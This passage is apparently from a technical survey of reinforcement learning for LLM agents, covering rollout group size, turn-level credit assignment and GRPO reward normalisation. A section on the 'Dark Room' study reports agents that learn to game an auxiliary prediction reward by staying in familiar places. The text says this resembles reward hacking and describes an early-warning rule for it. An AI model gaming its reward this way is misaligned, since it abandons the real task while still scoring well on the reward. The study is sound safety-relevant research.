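*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this probability signal coverage. For $p=0.05$ and $n=8$, every rollout fails with probability $0.95^8\approx0.66$ and the chance that every rollout succeeds is negligible, so coverage is 34%. With 32 rollouts, the chance that all fail drops to 0.19 and coverage rises to 81%.

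| Success rate | Coverage, 8 rollouts | Coverage, 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 81% |
| 99% | 8% | 28% |

The table is symmetric because swapping $p$ and $1-p$ leaves the formula unchanged. A task the agent has almost mastered gives as little signal as one it almost never solves.

Solving the formula for $n$ shows that getting a mixed group 90% of the time takes about 45 rollouts at a success rate of 5%, and about 230 at 1%. An average success rate can make coverage look better than it is. If half the tasks are impossible and the agent solves the rest 10% of the time, the average is 5%, but coverage is 28% with 8 rollouts and 48% with 32. It can never exceed 50%, because the agent never succeeds on the impossible tasks.

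A single turn can be the bottleneck. *PivotOPD* (2026) examined an eight-billion-parameter model that failed 111 of 140 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In 72 of those failures, the agent stayed on track until one pivotal turn. After 120 steps of training to match a teacher's probabilities on the model's own attempts, the correct action still had a probability below 1% at every pivotal turn. Even if eight rollouts all reached such a turn, the chance that any of them took the correct action would be less than 8%.

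### Larger groups and a steadier policy

Pu and colleagues tested larger groups on AppWorld, where an agent writes and runs Python to operate everyday applications and hidden tests check the result. Earlier projects on this benchmark used groups of eight or fewer, and some dropped the hardest tasks as harmful. Pu and colleagues argue that the hard tasks only lacked signal. Their recipe, CANOPY, keeps all 90 training tasks, samples 32 rollouts for each at every step, and gives a reward of 1 only when every test passes.

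All-fail groups disappeared within about the first 10 of the 90 steps. Later, as the average training reward passed 0.99, most groups contained only successes. The hardest tasks kept producing mixed groups the longest. Large groups are useful at this stage too, because at a 99% success rate a group of 32 is more than three times as likely as a group of eight to include a failure.

Pu and colleagues also blame stalled training on what they call policy drift, and give four causes:

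- Without a KL penalty, repeated training on a small set of tasks narrows the policy's outputs.
- When a batch of rollouts serves several updates, the later updates learn from an older policy's behaviour.
- Averaging the loss within each rollout before averaging across rollouts gives less weight to each token of a long rollout.
- Rewards for partial success can pull the policy towards the partial measure instead of the goal.

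CANOPY therefore uses a small KL penalty, updates once per batch, weights all of the agent's tokens equally and gives no partial credit. It also discards rollouts that a server fault ended, which would otherwise look like failures. This precaution seems to matter a great deal. Before Pu and colleagues stabilised their AppWorld server, similar runs stalled near 47% success, and afterwards comparable recipes reached 73–74%.

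A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 83.2% of the standard test tasks, up from 32.4% before training. A single run scored 86.9%, the top score on the public leaderboard in February 2026, and 67.6% on a harder set. With groups of 16 and some other changes, the same approach raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 31.3% to 47.9%.

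Pu and colleagues then retrained the AppWorld model, changing one part of the recipe at a time. The success rates below are lower than 83.2% because the agent had fewer turns and less context at test time.

| Change | Final training reward | Final entropy | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 0.217 | 79.5% |
| Partial credit for each test passed | 0.999 | 0.194 | 77.7% |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | 0.994 | 0.140 | 74.1% |
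| Hardest tasks removed | 0.993 | 0.093 | 73.5% |
| No KL penalty | 0.984 | 0.038 | 72.5% |
| Groups of 8 | 0.931 | 0.156 | 63.1% |
| Two updates per batch | 0.946 | 0.036 | 62.1% |

Every version ended with a training reward above 0.93, but test success varied by more than 17 points. Partial credit gave the highest training reward but not the best test result. Runs that kept higher entropy generally had higher test success, but the run with groups of eight had the third-highest entropy and the second-lowest success. This exception fits the idea that a shortage of signal is a separate problem from a narrowing policy.

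The run without a KL penalty also ended with a gradient norm of about 47,000, while no other run exceeded 0.07. But dropping the penalty helped in the first RAGEN project. Pu and colleagues suggest that training recipes can omit the penalty when they have plenty of fresh tasks, whereas CANOPY reuses the same 90 tasks at every step.

These comparisons do not isolate each cause. Each version was trained only once, and the run with groups of eight used a quarter as many rollouts in total, so some of its 16-point loss may come from less data. Making two updates per batch also doubled the number of updates and halved the data used for each one.

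### Stopping uninformative groups early

Large groups take a lot of compute when each rollout runs for dozens of turns, so it would help to know early which groups will be uninformative. *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) collected 100 groups of eight rollouts on ALFWorld from a seven-billion-parameter model. In 25 groups every rollout failed, and in 14 every rollout succeeded. That many uniform groups suggests that difficulty varied widely between tasks, because if the agent had a 40% chance of success on every task, fewer than 2% of groups of eight would be uniform.

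Zhai and Wang measured how much the action sequences within a group differed partway through. They used edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. At step 15 of 30, this measure distinguished mixed groups from uniform ones with an AUROC of 0.77, meaning a randomly chosen mixed group had more varied actions than a randomly chosen uniform group 77% of the time.

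The stopping rule acts at step 10, when there is more computation left to save. It would have stopped 21 of the 100 groups, 17 of which were uniform. It would have caught 10 of the 25 all-fail groups. The other 15 failed in more varied ways, and a threshold loose enough to catch them would have stopped too many mixed groups. In the four groups it would have stopped by mistake, the rollouts all began with the same drawer-by-drawer search but ended differently.

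The rule shortened full training runs by 10.7%. Success on held-out tasks was 44.0% with the rule and 41.5% without it, a difference that was not significant over four random seeds. Zhai and Wang attribute the gain to larger updates, because removing zero-advantage rollouts from the batch average made the gradient 1.16 times as long. This explanation is doubtful because they trained with a version of Adam, which largely cancels a lasting change in gradient length.

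### One reward spread over many turns

Even in a mixed group, GRPO gives every turn of a rollout the same advantage, whether or not the turn helped. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) argues that this makes signals noisy and learning inefficient.

In *Drowning in Routine*, an ICML workshop paper, Pernot and Retault (2026) work out how much this weakens the learning signal. They call a turn routine if the final reward has the same probability distribution whichever action the policy takes there, and critical otherwise. For a coding agent, the turn where it chooses which file to patch is probably critical. Once it has decided to look at the test failures, running the whole test suite or only the failing test makes little difference to the reward. The decision density $\rho$ is the expected number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns, $T$.

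The gradient from one rollout with advantage $A$ splits into two sums, where $s_t$ is the score function for turn $t$:

$$\hat g=A\sum_{t\ \text{critical}}s_t\;+\;A\sum_{t\ \text{routine}}s_t.$$

At a routine turn, the choice of action does not affect the reward, and the score function averages to zero over the policy's choices. The summed gradient contribution of routine turns therefore also averages to zero, so these turns do not bias the update, but they add noise in any finite batch. Turn-level credit can remove this noise. Since no action at a routine turn changes the expected reward, a perfect critic gives each one an advantage of zero.

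To find how the noise grows, Pernot and Retault keep the number of critical turns fixed and add routine ones. They assume that:

- the signal and noise from the critical turns stay within fixed limits;
- the number of routine turns grows in proportion to the episode's length;
- advantages do not vanish on rollouts with many routine turns, as they would if every reward in the group were equal;
- the policy still varies its actions on routine turns, and the resulting noise adds up roughly as independent noise would.

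The variance of the trajectory-level gradient then grows in proportion to $T$, while that of the turn-level gradient stays bounded. Up to constant factors, the ratio of their signal-to-noise ratios is

$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{trajectory}}}\propto\sqrt T\propto\rho^{-1/2}.$$

In an episode of 50 turns where only 2 matter, $\rho=0.04$. If the trajectory-level and turn-level gradients have the same expected value and each turn with a nonzero advantage adds one unit of variance, the trajectory-level gradient has 50 units of variance and the turn-level gradient has 2. The turn-level signal-to-noise ratio is therefore $\sqrt{50/2}=5$ times as high, and trajectory-level training would need 25 times as many rollouts to match it. If all 50 turns mattered, the two signal-to-noise ratios would be equal, so the difference depends on the density of decisions rather than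 the length of the episode.

The advantage shrinks quickly under less ideal conditions. If the policy is nearly deterministic on the 48 routine turns and each adds only 0.1 units of variance, the ratio falls from 5 to about 1.8. An imperfect critic also lowers the ratio. If its errors average to zero and add variance $\sigma^2$ per turn, the ratio becomes proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho+\sigma^2}$, or about 1.9 in the example when $\sigma^2=0.25$. Errors that do not average to zero are worse, because they push the update in the wrong direction and more rollouts will not correct them.

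Pernot and Retault tested the theory with a small transformer in an artificial environment called Diluted Doors. At critical turns only one door is correct, and at routine turns every path leads to an equivalent position. The signal-to-noise ratio of turn-level credit was 17.4 times that of trajectory-level credit when one turn in every 51 was critical, and 2.3 times when there were no routine turns. The fitted exponent was −0.508, close to the predicted −0.5.

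The effect on training was much smaller. At the lowest density, trajectory-level credit needed about 2.1 times as many training steps as turn-level credit to reach an average reward of 0.9. When every turn was critical, the two needed about the same number. Comparing steps favors turn-level credit because it leaves out the extra rollouts used to estimate the value of each visited state. Pernot and Retault did not test language-model agents, and they note that nobody has measured decision density in them.

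### When turn-level credit helps

Training an accurate critic for a language model is difficult. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which assigns turn-level credit without a critic. It finds identical states in different rollouts of the same task and compares the returns that followed each action, giving less weight to later rewards. If several rollouts reach the same page of an online shop, GiGPO can compare clicking the first item, clicking the second and moving to the next page. This comparison gives each action a turn-level advantage, which GiGPO adds to the usual advantage for the whole rollout.

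Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, compared GiGPO with other methods and with their own refinement of it. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds:

| Model size and task | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO | AdaStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, ALFWorld | 45.6 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| 4 billion, ALFWorld | 38.5 | 77.6 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| 7 billion, ALFWorld | 43.2 | 80.5 | 92.7 | 97.7 |
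| 1.7 billion, WebShop | 61.1 | 38.8 | 64.6 | 65.2 |
| 4 billion, WebShop | 61.4 | 70.4 | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| 7 billion, WebShop | 68.7 | 66.1 | 77.6 | 82.4 |

GiGPO beat GRPO in five of the six settings, but did no better than GRPO for the smallest model on ALFWorld. Like GiGPO, PPO can distinguish good turns from bad ones, which it does through its critic, yet it did far worse than GRPO on ALFWorld. An inaccurate critic would explain this, although the experiment did not test the critic's accuracy.

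*Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GiGPO gives a step no turn-level signal if no other rollout shares its context or if all the matching steps have the same return. Turn-level comparison therefore cannot provide a signal under a success-only reward when every rollout in the group fails, because every return is zero.

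Grouping steps by their current state can also introduce bias. Two rollouts may reach the same page with different histories, and an action that is sensible after one may be redundant after the other. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng et al., 2026) compared GiGPO's advantage estimates with those from steps that shared their recent history as well as their current state. GiGPO's estimates were noticeably biased, though GRPO's were more so. Using only steps with matching histories makes the estimates noisy, because such steps are rare and their groups are small.

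Events after an action add another error to its estimated advantage. In one WebShop task, two rollouts included the same correct click and both succeeded, one after 8 steps and the other after 23. GiGPO gave the click an advantage of +3.33 in the short rollout and −1.51 in the long one. In an ALFWorld task that required a cooled pot, GiGPO gave washing the pot an advantage of +4.13 because the rollout happened to succeed later, even though washing does nothing to cool the pot.

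AdaStep reduces such errors by weighting the turn-level advantage at each state by the share of the variation in returns that comes from the choice of action:

$$w(s)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between an action that leads to success 60% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time. The variance due to the action is 0.01 and the total variance is 0.25, so the weight is 0.04. The effect of the choice is hard to detect in a single outcome, even though it changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

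Many states have too few repeated actions to estimate this weight. Wang and colleagues found that keeping GiGPO's full turn-level advantage at these states worked better than dropping it, with 97.6% success on ALFWorld compared with 92.2%. Noisy turn-level credit was apparently better than none, but giving it too much weight at every state reduced success.

One could instead restart many rollouts from the same turn and compare the results. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2025) shows that this takes a lot of computation when much of the task remains. Suppose the agent chooses correctly at a turn half the time, and succeeds only 5% of the time after a correct choice. It then takes about 76 rollouts after the correct choice before the estimated benefit is as large as its typical error. The number of rollouts needed grows exponentially with the number of decisions still to come. A critic avoids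 the need for so many rollouts by learning each state's value from the next state's, but its own errors then enter the estimate.

### Whether outcome reward is enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from total rewards needs no more data than learning from a reward for each step, up to factors polynomial in the episode's length. The result assumes a fixed set of recorded rollouts that covers the states and actions a good policy would need. If an agent never takes the right action at a pivotal turn, its rollouts do not meet this condition.

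Polynomial factors can still be large. The extra error in Jia and colleagues' bound grows with the number of turns to the power 3/2 and shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts. Going from 5 turns to 50 could therefore take up to 1,000 times as much data to guarantee the same error, other things being equal. Their method also fits a reward for each step so that the step rewards in a rollout add up to its recorded total, then trains on those rewards instead of giving every turn the same credit. The theorem shows that outcomes contain enough information to work out which steps mattered, but GRPO may still use that information inefficiently.

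CANOPY is practical evidence for outcome reward. Its agents averaged 42.5 turns per rollout and learned from one success-or-failure reward, with the same advantage for every turn. Partial credit did not help, but it was also a single number given at the end, so the comparison is weak evidence about turn-level credit. CANOPY also averaged each update over 2,880 rollouts, and the AppWorld run took about 2,690 GPU-hours. Averaging over that many rollouts reduces the noise from routine turns, so CANOPY's success does not contradict Pernot and Retault. Pu and colleagues limit their claim to tasks where the agent works by running code and a program can check the result.

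No experiment here compares CANOPY with turn-level credit at equal compute. The case for turn-level credit is strongest when averaging over thousands of rollouts is impractical, only a few turns matter, and different rollouts often pass through the same states.

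## How reward normalisation turns small differences into large updates

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. This step, called std normalisation, removes the scale of the reward differences and keeps only their relative spacing. A group whose rewards differ by hundredths of a point can therefore produce as large a policy update as one whose rewards differ by whole points.

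Take four rollouts with returns (total rewards) of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Their mean is 0.025 and their standard deviation is about 0.0112, so the first rollout gets an advantage of (0.01 − 0.025)/0.0112 ≈ −1.34. Returns ten times larger give the same result:

| Returns | Standard deviation | Return minus mean | Normalised advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.0112 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
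| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.112 | −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Multiplying every return by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the normalised returns stay the same. The only exception comes from the small constant that implementations add to the denominator. If that constant is one millionth, it makes no practical difference until the standard deviation is nearly that small.

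Suppose all eight attempts at a Sokoban puzzle fail, four after five moves (a reward of −0.5) and four after ten (−1.0). The quick failures get an advantage of +1 and the slow ones −1. If four attempts had solved the puzzle and scored 10.6 while the other four scored −1.0, the advantages would also be +1 and −1. GRPO therefore reinforces failing quickly in the first group as strongly as it reinforces solving the puzzle in the second.

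Small reward differences produce large updates only when the group contains no larger ones. A single success among the eight attempts would raise the standard deviation to nearly 4, and the half-point reward gap between quick and slow failures would then produce an advantage gap of about 0.13 instead of 2.

### Noise at full weight

The division enlarges noise as well as small differences. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues prove a lower limit, or floor, on the error of a prompt's normalised gradient. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the random noise in the reward, $\mathrm{RV}$ the total reward variance, $G$ the number of rollouts and $s$ the score function. Then

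$$\mathbb E\|\hat g-g\|^2\;\ge\;\frac1G\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{RV}}\cdot\mathbb E\|s\|^2.$$

Without the division, the same argument gives a floor of $\sigma^2\,\mathbb E\|s\|^2/G$, which does not depend on how much the rollouts differ in quality. Dividing advantages by $\sqrt{\mathrm{RV}}$ multiplies the squared error by $1/\mathrm{RV}$, so with the noise variance fixed at 1, the floor is fifty times higher on a prompt with a reward variance of 2 than on one with a variance of 100.

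The floor is bounded, however, because $\mathrm{RV}$ includes the noise, so $\sigma^2/\mathrm{RV}$ never exceeds 1. In Sokoban, $\sigma$ is zero, so the floor is also zero.

The division also scales a prompt's signal and noise by the same factor, so that prompt's signal-to-noise ratio does not change. The damage occurs when a batch mixes prompts, because normalisation gives the advantages on every prompt the same typical size. A prompt where reward differences come entirely from luck then gets as much weight as one where they come from skill.

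### A reward for predicting the next observation

People who train agents often add small rewards at each step, because success alone is too rare to learn from quickly. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) uses 74 training runs to investigate what standard-deviation normalisation does to these rewards. Yu Wang, an independent researcher and not the lead author of the RAGEN papers, registered predictions about the runs before they finished.

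The title refers to a puzzle about the theory that brains try to minimise surprise. If that were all they did, an animal should look for a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen.

In the main experiments, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters learned household chores in ALFWorld. Each training step used eight tasks with four rollouts each, and a rollout could last 50 steps. Success earned 10 points, failure earned 0, and each invalid action cost 0.1. At every step the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location and whether it would see any objects. A program compared the prediction with what the agent then observed and gave it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The extra reward was the change in that score, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda=0.1$:

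$$r_t=\lambda(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}).$$

The prediction reward can change an episode's total reward by at most 0.1, one hundredth of the reward for success, because the intermediate scores cancel and leave only $\lambda(\Phi_T-\Phi_0)$. It resembles potential-based shaping, a standard technique that adds the change in some function of the environment's state and provably leaves the best policy unchanged. That proof does not apply here, because it requires a function that does not depend on the policy, and $\Phi$ scores the agent's own predictions.

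The trouble starts in all-fail groups, where every rollout earns the same task reward of 0. Let $s_i$ now stand for rollout $i$'s total change in prediction score and $p_i$ for its total penalty for invalid actions. Its return is $\lambda s_i-p_i$, and its normalised advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)-(p_i-\bar p)}{\mathrm{std}(\lambda s-p)+\epsilon}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\mathrm{std}(s)}.$$

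The arrow applies when predictions account for nearly all of the variation in the group. The coefficient then cancels (Wang's Proposition 1), as the factor of ten did in the first example, so cutting $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01 to weaken the prediction reward gives the same update. If penalties account for nearly all of the variation instead, the advantage depends only on them, and $\lambda$ again has no effect.

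### Advantages of 5 to 9

Wang measured positive and negative advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9 in all-fail groups. Normalising four returns cannot produce values this large. If the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by $n-1$, no normalised value among $n$ numbers can exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt n$ in magnitude, which is 1.5 for $n=4$.

The software treats each step of a rollout as a separate sample with its own reward. It pools the steps of all four rollouts, up to 4 × 50 = 200 values, and normalises them with a single mean and standard deviation. With 200 values, the largest possible normalised reward is about 14. A step would reach that maximum if it earned a reward and the other 199 earned nothing.

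Less extreme cases can also produce values near 5. Suppose the prediction score rises by 1 on four of the 200 steps, falls by 1 on four others and stays the same on the rest. The rewards are then +0.1, −0.1 and 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so each of the eight steps where the score changed gets an advantage of about +5 or −5.

Pooling also explains why the limit on the total reward gives no protection. The normalisation uses the rewards for individual steps, not their total, and these rewards keep varying as long as the agent visits different places and sometimes predicts wrongly.

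### The loop and its end state

Training now rewards predictability within all-fail groups. The agent drifts towards familiar places, where its predictions are accurate, and solves fewer tasks. More groups then become all-fail, so the prediction reward determines more of the update. In a run with groups of eight, the share of all-fail groups rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.00 and stayed there, whereas in healthy runs it fell to about 0.25.

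The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose to 34.4% at step 25, began to decline near step 45 and reached 0% at step 85. The 8-billion-parameter agent peaked at 40.6% and fell to 0% at step 65, and the smallest agent reached 0% at step 30. Wang had predicted that the largest model would collapse last, but it collapsed before the 4-billion-parameter one, so Wang revised the theory to describe a race between learning to predict and learning the task.

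All three models ended with a prediction accuracy of 1.0, a success rate of 0 and episodes that ran the full 50 steps. Wang replayed 12 episodes each from a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent and a healthy one. The collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, against 4.6 for the healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, against 21%. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, against 17.3%. This behaviour is a text version of the dark room problem, in which an agent predicts accurately by staying where little changes, and it at least resembles reward hacking.

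### Removing one ingredient at a time

If Wang's account is right, collapse happens only when the prediction reward, the division and the all-fail groups are all present, so removing any one of them should prevent it. The table shows results for the four-billion-parameter model. The late-training figures are averages over the last six checks, each on 32 games, and the last column gives a separate evaluation of the final model.

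| Setup | Late in training | 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: no prediction reward, with division | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward, with division | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, no division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward normalised separately and capped | 31.2% | 27.9% |
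| Random reward with matched variance | 23.4% | not run |

The comparison between 1.0% and 51.6% is the best evidence in the study, because the two runs differ in only one setting. Removing the division did not make the prediction reward useful, though, since the agent did about as well without any prediction reward.

Dropping all-fail groups also prevented collapse, even though it discarded 23% to 77% of the samples at each step. Wang calls this a partial rescue because late success was ten points below the baseline. But the gap was only about two points on the 140 games, and the baseline's late success ranged from 39.1% to 51.6% across three seeds, so the method may not have reduced success at all. A filter that drops only groups with zero reward variance would not have helped, because the prediction reward gives all-fail groups some variance.

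Wang tested Proposition 1 directly with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 respectively, with no trend, and all three runs collapsed.

The penalty is harder to rule out at the smallest coefficient, however. The healthy agent in the replay took invalid actions 17.3% of the time. At that rate, the penalties alone have a standard deviation of about 0.038 per step, while a prediction reward with $\lambda=0.01$ can have one of at most 0.01. If the larger model made mistakes at a similar rate early in training, penalties would have dominated most of its all-fail groups. The prediction reward would have dominated only later, or in groups without invalid actions. Wang recorded only the averages of the two terms and acknowledges that the coefficient sweep cannot separate them. The baseline agents had the same penalty and the same division but never collapsed,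 which is better evidence against blaming the penalty.

Larger groups did not prevent success from falling to zero. With the total number of rollouts held constant, it reached zero at step 85 with groups of four, step 135 with groups of eight and step 80 with groups of sixteen.

The choice of algorithm mattered, since only GiGPO, which keeps the division by a group's standard deviation, collapsed. PPO has no groups, and its agent finished at 37.5%. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others but does not divide, and it finished at 40.6%, against 44.8% without the prediction reward. REINFORCE++ divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch and finished at 48.4%, against 55.2% without the prediction reward. These are single runs, so the differences of a few points mean little.

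The failure also occurred in WebShop, where the agent's purchase earns a score between 0 and 1. With a catalogue of 1,000 products, success was 1.0% with the prediction reward, compared with 60.4% for the baseline, and removing the division raised it to 59.4%. With 1.18 million products, the agent performed about as well as its baseline for about 60 steps and then collapsed. Strict all-fail groups do not form in WebShop because its scores are graded. The condition for collapse is therefore that the prediction reward varies more than the task reward, which is broader than universal failure.

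### Which extra rewards are dangerous

Wang proposes judging an extra reward by how its variance changes during training. Under std normalisation, the reward is dangerous to the extent that it keeps varying within groups and that variation dominates the advantages. Its size doesn't matter, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. If the agent masters the reward and every rollout earns the same amount, the reward drops out of the advantages (Wang's Proposition 2).

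A reward for reporting confidence fits Wang's criterion. The agent soon reported confidence every time, so the reward became constant and the run did not collapse. Wang predicted that a reward for improvements in prediction accuracy would also be safe, because it should fade once the agent had nothing left to learn. But accuracy levelled off at 0.92 and kept fluctuating, and success ended at 28.1%. This and other tests led Wang to revise the criterion to consider variance throughout training instead of only at mastery.

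The random reward in the last row of the table had the same variance as the prediction reward, but the agent could not influence it. Wang expected another collapse. Success fell to 23.4%, well below every baseline run, but the agent never became stuck at zero. Amplified noise evidently does harm by itself, but a permanent collapse seems to require a signal the agent can learn to control.

Meeting both conditions does not guarantee collapse. The reward for improving predictions and a reward for accurate recall both met them, but neither led to a permanent collapse. The recall reward was not clearly harmful, since its agent scored 44.3% on the 140 games and the baseline averaged 44.1% over three seeds. Wang revised the criterion in light of these runs, so its agreement with them is weak support. The criterion is a reason to monitor an extra reward's variance, but it cannot show that the reward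 is safe.

### Failed recoveries and an early warning

Wang tried three ways to revive collapsed agents:

- Training the smallest model for another 120 steps left it at zero.
- Gradually reducing $\lambda$ to zero came too late. Performance turned down while the coefficient was still about 0.068, and some 30 final steps with almost no prediction reward brought no improvement.
- Removing the division 70 steps after an agent first reached zero cut its advantages from 5–9 to about 0.1, but all 11 checks over the next 50 steps still showed 0% success.

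By then every group fails, so the task reward gives no direction, and the predictions are perfect, so the prediction reward gives almost none. Removing the amplifier at that point leaves the agent with almost nothing to learn from. Entropy rose again after the collapse, to between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model, but the success rate did not recover. Reducing the coefficient to zero earlier, while the agent was still improving, prevented collapse, and that run finished at 40.1%.

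Early detection matters because recovery failed. Wang's warning rule requires that, during a run, entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 0.95, and episodes have reached 95% of the maximum length. A warning based on low entropy alone would have caused false alarms. In one healthy run, entropy fell to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%.

Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and then applied the rule once to fourteen others. The rule detected all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps before success fell to a level from which it never recovered. It also raised an alarm on one of the eleven runs that had not collapsed, the one with the confidence reward. That run later scored only 38.6% on the 140 games, so the alarm may not have been entirely false.

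Wang fixed the thresholds before testing them, which makes the result more credible. But the test included only three collapses, and two of the healthy runs had helped to motivate the rule. Wang never scored the rule on several later collapses, including both in WebShop. The rule's central measurement, prediction accuracy, also exists only when the agent makes predictions, so other extra rewards would need their own rules.

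### A collapse without amplification

In another set of runs, Wang trained the model directly to reproduce the correct prediction text instead of rewarding its predictions, and kept the usual GRPO updates. This extra loss is not part of the advantage calculation, so standard-deviation normalisation cannot amplify it.

At four billion parameters, the method did no apparent harm, with late success rates of 69.3%, 63.5% and 50.0% across three seeds. Training on random words produced 73.4%, 77.6% and 60.9%, so the content of the predictions did not explain the gains. At eight billion parameters, two of three seeds collapsed to zero and the third scored 85.0% on the 140 games. In one of the collapsed runs, entropy fell from 0.45 to 0.03 and responses shrank from 179 tokens per step to 36. Halving the weight of the extra loss kept that run from ending in collapse. Wang's account of amplified rewards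 does not cover these collapses, and the warning rule would miss them because episode length may not reach its maximum.

The rest of the evidence also has limits. Wang reproduced the main collapse at four billion parameters with a second seed, but ran most of the controls only once. Training used 32 rollouts per step, a quarter of the usual budget for ALFWorld, so agents with more data might solve enough tasks to escape the loop. All the comparisons use one model family and one design for the prediction reward. These limits cast little doubt on the drop from about 50% to 1%, but they make differences of ten points much less reliable.

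### The case against dividing

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation biases training towards questions that are too easy or too hard. When nearly all answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it increases the question's weight. This criticism came before anyone connected the division with prediction rewards.

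"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" also criticises GRPO for averaging the loss over each response's length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets one-tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so the policy learns to write longer answers when it is wrong. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which removes the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage is then the reward minus the group mean. In the paper's experiments, this stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer while maintaining reasoning performance.

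Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of the difficulty bias for rewards of 0 and 1. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Let $\Delta s$ be the average score function of the correct answers minus that of the incorrect ones. The two updates are then

$$g_{\text{GRPO}}=\sigma\,\Delta s,\qquad g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=\sigma^2\,\Delta s.$$

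$\sigma$ is 0.33 when one answer in eight is correct and 0.5 when four are. For the same $\Delta s$, GRPO's update on the first group is 66% as large as on the second, while Dr. GRPO's is 44% as large. Both methods make their largest updates on evenly split groups. *What Broke & Why* describes very easy and very hard prompts as getting larger advantages than evenly split ones, but only the rare answer in each group gets a larger advantage, and the update as a whole is smaller.

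On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that dividing by the standard deviation raises the easiest and hardest problems' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. This can help. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, each modelled only as an adjustable probability of success, GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

The division also doesn't correct other errors in the advantage. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures, and on a hard prompt these groups have, on average, a higher success rate than the prompt's true rate. According to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), GRPO therefore undervalues correct answers on hard prompts and overvalues them on sufficiently easy ones, with or without normalisation.

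### The case for an adaptive step size

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends the division as a way of choosing step sizes. Optimisation methods commonly take small steps where the objective has high curvature, meaning its slope changes quickly, because a large step could overshoot. They take larger steps where the curvature is low. For rewards of 0 and 1, Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward near the current policy is at most proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes GRPO take larger steps on prompts where larger steps are safe.

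They also prove a convergence bound for the divided update. It is the bound for the undivided update multiplied by 2.5 times the average standard deviation, so division tightens the bound whenever that average is below 0.4. The highest possible average is 0.5. In one run with a seven-billion-parameter model, the multiplier was 0.47. The proof assumes exact gradients, a simplified policy, one correct answer per question and prompts whose gradients do not interfere with each other. In real runs, the gradients were nearly independent at first but interfered more as training continued.

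The experiments partly agree with the theory. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on school mathematics for 300 iterations, dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation scored higher than not dividing, by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. The two methods were indistinguishable for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on problems it could already mostly solve. The theory predicts this second result, because an adaptive step helps only when prompts differ in how much their rewards vary.

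Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the division improved the average score by 0.06 when an eight-billion-parameter model learned to express its uncertainty. In ALFWorld, removing it raised the score of Wang's agent without a prediction reward from 42.9% to 57.9% on the 140 games. But in the *RAGEN-2* comparison of algorithms without filtering, Dr. GRPO scored 23.2% on FrozenLake, against 70.9% for GRPO, and roughly matched GRPO on the other three tasks. Dr. GRPO can also change how the loss handles length, so the FrozenLake gap may not be due to the division alone.

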